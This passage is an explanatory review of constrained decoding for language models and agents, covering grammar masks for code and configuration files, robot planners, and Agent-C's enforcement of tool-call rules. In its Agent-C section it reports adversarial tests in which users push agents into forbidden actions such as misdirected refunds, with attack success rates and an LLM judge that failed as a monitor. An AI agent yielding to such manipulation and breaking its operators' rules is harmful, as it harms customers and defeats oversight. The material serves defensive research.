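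The model's probabilities support this explanation. At low randomness, pruned programs were significantly less probable per token than unpruned ones in 22 percent of tasks on average. Gemma-2-2B showed no such difference on HumanEval tasks that it solved both with and without the pruner.

Forbidden programs cause only part of the harm. With the pruner, 3.5 percent of the HumanEval programs by Qwen2.5-32B hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, and software crashes caused further failures. A faster and more robust pruner might recover part of the ten-point loss. These problems may also help explain why the two studies disagree about the same pruner, but Biagiola and colleagues do not establish the reason.

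They then trained two of the models to write programs that the pruner permits. With the pruner, Qwen2.5-32B's score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below the 82.0 percent it reached without the pruner. After training, Gemma-2-2B scored about the same with and without the pruner, mainly because its score without the pruner had fallen.

To test a pruner that permits every valid answer, they turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files. This pruner enforces the whole grammar, though it misses a few other errors such as duplicate keys. They also made stricter versions that forbid a harmless feature. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the right file over 100 tasks, each run ten times:

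| Model | No pruner | Full grammar | No comments | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

With the full grammar, the smallest model gained 16.8 points, while the largest gained nothing because it rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding one optional space then reduced the largest model's score by 97 percent, and most of its attempts ran out of time. The space does not affect a file's meaning, so every file still had a permitted equivalent. But the model almost always writes that space when allowed, and the permitted versions were so improbable that it rarely finished one.

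These results are compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. The proof does not apply to the TypeScript pruner or the stricter TOML pruners, because they exclude strings that would have counted as correct. The full TOML grammar excludes no such strings, and accuracy rose or stayed the same with it. Nguyen and colleagues also often applied the mask only to a short answer, after the model had reasoned without it, whereas Biagiola and colleagues applied it to the whole program.

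A strict mask can also improve code if it draws on accurate information. When Zhang and colleagues limited the names in SQL queries to those that existed in the database, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76 to 100 percent. But they stress that a mask doesn't guarantee that a program is correct or that the model will finish writing it.

Researchers disagree mainly about how often a pruner permits every correct answer, and what to do when it cannot. Nguyen and colleagues think it usually does in practice, which is plausible for JSON with an open answer field. Biagiola and colleagues argue that a pruner for a language with a complex type system must either permit some invalid programs or forbid some valid ones. They recommend forbidding some valid ones, because every finished program then satisfies the rules. Their own results cast some doubt on this recommendation,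 since the TOML pruner that let duplicate keys through never lowered accuracy, while the stricter TypeScript pruner lowered it by up to ten points. If a compiler will check the finished program anyway, a pruner that permits a few invalid programs seems better.

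## What the guarantee is worth where safety matters

Van Krieken and colleagues call symbolic pruning critical where safety and verifiability are crucial, and they name medicine as an example. They did not test it there. Their experiments cover sums of handwritten digits, sudoku grids and routes on game maps, where a wrong answer harms nobody. The case for pruning in safety-critical systems therefore starts as an argument, which has five premises:

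1. Some outputs are unacceptable, however rarely they occur.
2. A formal constraint can describe all of these outputs.
3. A trained model gives them some probability.
4. An exact pruner removes that probability.
5. The software and everything downstream preserve the result.

If all five conditions hold, the system never does anything unacceptable. We can prove mathematically that softmax keeps every probability above zero and that an exact pruner produces only valid answers. But whether the constraint covers every danger, and whether the rest of the system works as intended, depends on the application.

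Even a small chance of breaking a constraint matters when a system runs often. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chance of even 0.001 percent can be harmful in autonomous driving. At that rate, a system breaks the constraint about ten times in a million outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100,000 outputs is about 63 percent.

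Some dangers don't call for an absolute ban, though. Doctors sometimes prescribe a risky combination of medicines because the alternatives are worse. A pruner suits rules with no exceptions, or with exceptions that someone can write down. For other risks, a warning or a lower probability is better.

### A part small enough to check

Testing alone can show that violations are rare, but it takes many outputs. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.001 percent, a developer needs about 300,000 independent test outputs with no violations, and has to repeat the test whenever the network changes.

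A pruner can be much easier to verify than the network. Suppose a system recommends medicines one at a time and must never combine two that interact dangerously. The pruner compares each candidate with every medicine already chosen and forbids the candidate if any of those pairs is on a list of dangerous interactions. Every pair in the final recommendation is checked when the model chooses the second medicine in it, so no listed pair can get through. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after retraining. Pharmacists can inspect the list without knowing machine learning.

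*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) applies a related idea to robots. According to the paper, verifying a complete robot policy is infeasible with current tools because such policies mix safety decisions with large vision and language modules. Its design, FEARL, splits the policy into two modules. The first condenses the camera image and the instruction into a small set of numbers. The second combines these numbers with sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action. Many safety rules concern only the robot's physical surroundings, so developers can check them on the second module.

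### Plans that a household robot can carry out

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies constrained decoding to robot plans. A plan is a list of actions, such as opening the dishwasher, grabbing a mug and putting it inside. The system enforces two sets of rules with two finite automata.

The first automaton reads tokens and enforces syntax. It allows only known actions, objects in the scene, and correct JSON. The second reads whole actions and enforces preconditions and goals. It tracks where the robot is, what it is holding, which containers are open and which goals it has reached. If the dishwasher is closed, this automaton rejects any action that puts a mug in it.

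A single automaton for both jobs would need a state for every pair of states from the two separate automata. In a typical task, the two automata have about 57,000 states in total, but the combined one would have 350 million. (These figures fit automata with roughly 50,000 and 7,000 states.) Keeping them separate cuts memory from 107 terabytes to 1.6 gigabytes and computation by a factor of about 1,900.

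The difficulty is that the model may be halfway through writing an action when it chooses its next token. The program therefore considers every action $a$ that the text so far, $x$, could turn into:

$$P(\text{valid} \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x) \, P(\text{syntax} \mid x, a) \, P(\text{preconditions, goals} \mid \text{earlier actions}, a)$$

Suppose the model has written a grab command and then the letter p, which could begin "plate" or "pot". If the plate is in a closed cupboard, the last factor is zero for the plate, and only tokens that lead to the pot remain possible. That factor depends only on actions, so the program can compute it without the token automaton. The separation is exact if each list of actions has only one spelling in tokens, which the syntax rules enforce.

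Meta-Ctrl estimates the probabilities with hidden Markov models, as does Ctrl-G, the earlier system it extends. Poor estimates can make plans worse but not invalid. The lookahead covers up to 40 actions.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 household tasks:

| Rules enforced | Plans that could be executed | Subgoals reached | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.2% | 0% |
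| Syntax | 1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Syntax, preconditions and goals | 100% | 70.5% | 47% |

Enforcing syntax alone was nearly worthless here. When the constraints also covered preconditions and goals, every plan was executable, but more than half the tasks still failed, even though the system received the goals in formal terms. The automaton accepts only plans that meet every goal the system hasn't dropped, so the failures probably come from goals that were missing from the automaton or defined differently there than in the test.

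In another test, a syntax mask made the results worse. The model had to list the conditions that would lead to a goal, and it succeeded in 48.8 percent of cases without constraints. With the mask, 96 percent of its answers were executable but none succeeded. Asked to turn on a light, the model wrote only that the character should be next to the light, which was already true. With the full rules, it wrote that the light should be plugged in and switched on, and the overall success rate rose to 89.9 percent.

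Much of the system's success came from the rules. On 342 tasks in which the model had to write actions, a search program with the same automata and no language model completed 83.8 percent. Adding the language model with a plain mask gave 81.7 percent, and the full system reached 90.4 percent. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also moved the system to two newer language models without any training, changing about 40 lines of code for each. Neither model produced a formatting error or used an object in an impossible way, which supports the claim that the guarantee does not depend on the network.

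The system then controlled a real robot arm on three tasks, with 20 attempts at each. All 60 plans were valid, compared with 3 of 60 from the unconstrained model. The robot completed 51 attempts. Four of the other nine failed because it perceived the objects incorrectly, and five failed while it was carrying out the plan.

If no plan can satisfy the rules, Meta-Ctrl drops the preconditions and goals and enforces only syntax, rather than refusing the task. The result still looks like an ordinary plan, but the robot's actions are no longer guaranteed to meet their preconditions or achieve the goals. This may be reasonable in a benchmark that rewards attempts, but it is a poor default where a broken precondition could hurt somebody.

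### Rules about the order of actions

An agent can do harm by taking permitted actions in the wrong order. For example, a customer service agent should identify a customer before it opens their order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces such rules by controlling tool calls, the structured requests through which a language model reads records or operates other programs.

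One of the Agent-C rules allows the agent to look up an order only if an earlier call has identified the user and that user owns the order. Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and their results, and it can also query the shop's database. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether some continuation would satisfy the rules, which is a completability test on a history of actions. For example, if the rules require an agent to close every file it opens, the agent may still open one because it can close it later.

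Agent-C discards a call unless the solver confirms it within two minutes, so a timeout can block a permitted call but cannot let a forbidden one through. If the model is open, Agent-C then has it rewrite the call. Commercial providers do not reveal all the token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new answer. After a fixed number of failures, it issues a harmless error call that records the problem for the model's next step.

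Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C permits leaves the record compatible with the rules, but they can't guarantee that the agent will later do everything the rules require. For example, if the model ends the conversation while a file is still open, Agent-C can only report an error.

They tested the system on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which a user tries to make the agent break the rules, for instance by sending a refund to the wrong account. With Agent-C, all runs followed the rules and no attack succeeded. The table shows how the same models did without it, and how many ordinary tasks they completed in each case:

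| Model and setting | Rules followed, without | Attacks successful, without | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 11.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
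| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 5.9% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so part of the gain comes directly from preventing violations. The perfect scores follow from the design, because the attacks attempted actions the rules forbid. The test does not show what happens when an attacker finds a harmful action that the rules permit.

The results show that even a good model can break the rules often enough to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93.0 percent of ordinary shop tasks but in 23.5 percent of adversarial ones. Attackers look for rare failures, so the violation rate in ordinary use can greatly understate the risk.

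Using a second language model as a judge was much less reliable. With Qwen3-32B in the shop, the judge raised rule-following on ordinary tasks to 77.1 percent, but the agent completed only 9.6 percent of them. Attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, more often than with no protection.

### Rules with deadlines for robots

Some robot rules involve time, such as reaching a charger within 60 steps. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) describes a way to enforce these rules on models that choose among small movements, such as moving 20 centimetres forward or turning by 30 degrees. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. An earlier method, SafeDec, predicts only the next state, which is enough to keep a robot out of a room but not to determine whether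 it will still reach the charger in time.

Yüksel and Aksaray use a backup policy that they train only to satisfy the rule. For each possible action, their program simulates taking that action and then following the backup policy until the deadline. The mask allows the action if the simulated route satisfies the rule. The program then rescales the model's probabilities as usual.

They derive this rescaling as the smallest possible change to the model's distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. There is a short way to see why. Let $p$ be the model's distribution at one step, $Z$ the total probability of the allowed actions and $q$ the rescaled distribution. Any distribution $r$ that uses only allowed actions satisfies

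$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) - \log Z$$

The first term on the right is zero if $r = q$ and positive otherwise, so $q$ is the closest choice. This holds for a single step, but over a whole run the small changes can add up to a large distortion.

If the backup policy succeeds in the simulation, a valid continuation certainly exists, but if it fails, another policy might still have succeeded, so the mask can forbid useful actions. The mask never becomes empty as long as the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position and the robot moves exactly as in the simulation. If a wheel slips, the robot may end up where no action passes the test. The program then follows the backup policy without a guarantee.

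In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to find a laptop. It also had to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Yüksel and Aksaray combined three robot models with two backup policies and ran each combination 200 times. All 1,200 runs satisfied the rule, whereas the unmodified models, which had no information about it, never did. The rule made the laptop harder to find:

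| Laptop found | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule enforced | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| First backup policy | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Second backup policy | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

Both backup policies gave the same guarantee, but the robots did much worse at their main task with the second. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the second policy was more conservative and left fewer actions to choose from. They did not test the method on a physical robot, whose motion is less predictable.

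Masks of this kind need a list of possible actions, but a steering angle or a position can take any value in a range. For such values, Kurscheidt and colleagues set the probability to zero throughout a forbidden region and rescale the rest once. If every position in a 2-by-2 square is equally likely and an obstacle covers an area of 0.5, the density outside the obstacle rises from 1/4 to 1/3.5. For complicated regions, their program divides the permitted area into simple shapes and integrates over each exactly.

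### Hazards that the rules leave out

The most serious objection to the safety argument is that the rules may be incomplete. For example, a list of dangerous pairs of medicines does not prevent an overdose of a single medicine. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, calls the claim these methods support "narrow but strong". They can block unsafe actions, but only those that the encoded rules and model of the system identify as unsafe.

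*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be when a program learns the rules from data. The researchers started with recordings of acceptable driving and of robots moving among pedestrians. They created bad examples by altering these recordings, for instance by making a car drive too fast. A search program then looked for rules that separate the good examples from the bad. One rule it found keeps the robot at least 0.48 metres from obstacles and people.

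Nukapotula and colleagues used the rules as a shield that simulates five steps ahead and replaces an action if it would break a rule. In a driving simulator, collisions fell from 14 to 4. In a simulation of walking among people, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 38.1 to 18.5 percent for one policy and from 30.1 to 5.2 percent for another. These are large improvements, but far from a guarantee against collisions. When they checked the rules against 1,696 contacts with people in the simulator, the rules flagged only 51.8 percent.

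The rules were especially weak on hazards that the altered recordings did not include. When the researchers left out all examples of dangerous crowd density, the program kept only 4 percent of the gain in detection that those examples had produced.

Pruning makes a system safe only from the dangers that its designers have described. Defenders of pruning can correctly reply that an unpruned model has no protection against the other dangers either, and that a missing rule is easy to add and takes effect immediately, without retraining the network. But these points support a weaker conclusion than the one originally argued for.

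Writing the rules may become easier. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into formal rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B again followed the policy in every run and completed as many tasks as with the handwritten rules. But the written policy already stated what the agent had to avoid, so such a translation does not help with hazards nobody has noticed.

### Consistent answers to a misread situation

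A pruner checks an answer against the system's description of the world, and that description can be wrong. Yidou-Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds for the robot's estimated state. If the camera software reports that a closed dishwasher is open, the automaton will allow the robot to push a mug against the door.

The digit task shows how pruning can even hide such an error. Suppose two images show a 3 and an 8, but somebody enters their sum as 13 instead of 11. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.97 for 3 and 0.03 for 5, and the second image 0.99 for 8. The pruner removes 3 because no digit can be added to it to make 13. That leaves 5 for the first image and then 8 for the second, each with a rescaled probability of 1. The answer satisfies the constraint and appears certain, but the first digit is wrong, even though the network classified both images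 correctly before pruning.

The program could detect the conflict from the divisors it has already computed. Here they are 0.03 and 0.99, and their product shows that the network gave the chosen path a probability of about 3 percent before pruning. A system can record this product and request human review when it is unusually low. Long texts may have a low product even when the answer is ordinary, so the threshold would need to be calibrated for each task.

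Another defence is to track several possible states of the world, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest as an extension of their system. The pruner could then allow an action only if it is safe in every plausible state. This would prevent some accidents, but it would forbid more actions that are useful, and it would still fail if the true state were not among those considered.

### Faulty pruners and faulty connections

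A proof about an exact pruner does not apply if the program contains a mistake. Even the rule for long sums published in A-NeSI has a misprint that creates dead ends.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues checked for the opposite mistake, over-pruning, by running known solutions through their rules. In one benchmark, the rules rejected 17 of 100 reference plans. Some of the disagreement was deliberate, since the reference plans include opening buckets and baskets, which the rules treat as having no lid. But whether or not the rules are right, Meta-Ctrl falls back to syntax alone in these 17 tasks, so overly strict rules remove the protection they were meant to provide.

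Other failures occur at the interface between two programs. One scene contained objects named `shirt.0` and `t-shirt.1`. Meta-Ctrl's software shortened the second name to `shirt.1`, and the test program rejected the plan because no such object existed. The mismatch caused only an error message, but if the scene had contained another object named `shirt.1`, the robot could have handled the wrong one. Agent-C similarly depends on no other process changing the database during a run. If another process did, an order could change after Agent-C checked it and before the tool acted on it.

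Developers can reduce these risks with ordinary engineering practices such as testing the complete system, repeating critical checks immediately before an action, and having a separate team write the final checker. An advantage of pruning is that these practices are easier to apply to a small set of explicit rules than to a large network. Even with them, a proof about the pruner does not cover the whole system.

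### When no answer is acceptable

If the mask allows only treatments, the model has to recommend one, even if none is suitable. A pruner can make this worse by blocking a statement of uncertainty because it does not fit the required format.

The natural remedy is to count abstention, such as referring the patient to a doctor, as a valid answer. Its effect on pruning depends on when the model may abstain. If the model can abstain at every step, every partial answer has a valid completion, so an exact pruner no longer needs to exclude anything in advance. In the digit task, the pruner would allow a first digit of 3 for a sum of 13, because the model could still abstain afterwards. If the model can abstain only at the start, the pruner still looks ahead, but the model has to decide whether to abstain before writing any of the answer.

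A third possibility is to keep abstention outside the mask. The pruner considers only real answers, and a separate rule stops the process if the mask is empty or the divisors suggest a conflict. Agent-C's error call works somewhat like this. In one test, when a customer demanded a refund to an account other than the one used for the purchase, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Stopping is not always safe for a moving robot. Nukapotula and colleagues ran five missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians in a simulated factory. In one mission, the robot could not find a permitted new plan in time and collided with a pedestrian in a dense group. Such a system needs a fallback tested in advance, such as slowing down early or keeping an escape route open.

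### Checking finished answers instead

Like pruning, rejection sampling guarantees that no invalid answer gets out, provided the checker is correct. The checker is also simpler than a pruner because it only has to evaluate complete answers.

A system that checks its answers and has a limited number of attempts will sometimes have to refuse a request. If 99 percent of a model's answers are valid and the system allows three independent attempts, it fails about once in a million requests. If only 20 percent are valid, it fails about half the time. Checking and refusing is therefore hard to improve on when the model is strong and the rule is simple.

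Agent-C can rewrite part of a forbidden call or discard the call and ask the model again. With Qwen3-8B, both versions followed the rules in every run. Rewriting completed 42.1 percent of the shop tasks, compared with 36.5 percent for asking again, and used 40 percent fewer output tokens.

Refusal also shows that the model was about to do something forbidden, a benefit these figures do not measure. The forbidden choice may point to a misread input or an attack. A pruner replaces that choice with a permitted one, and nobody learns of the replacement unless the program logs it.

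When the model acts step by step, the program has to approve each action before it takes effect, because a check at the end comes too late. For rules with deadlines, it also has to look ahead. A plan or a prescription can be checked once it is complete, so the safest arrangement is a pruner that makes valid answers likely on the first attempt, followed by a separately written checker that can still reject the result.
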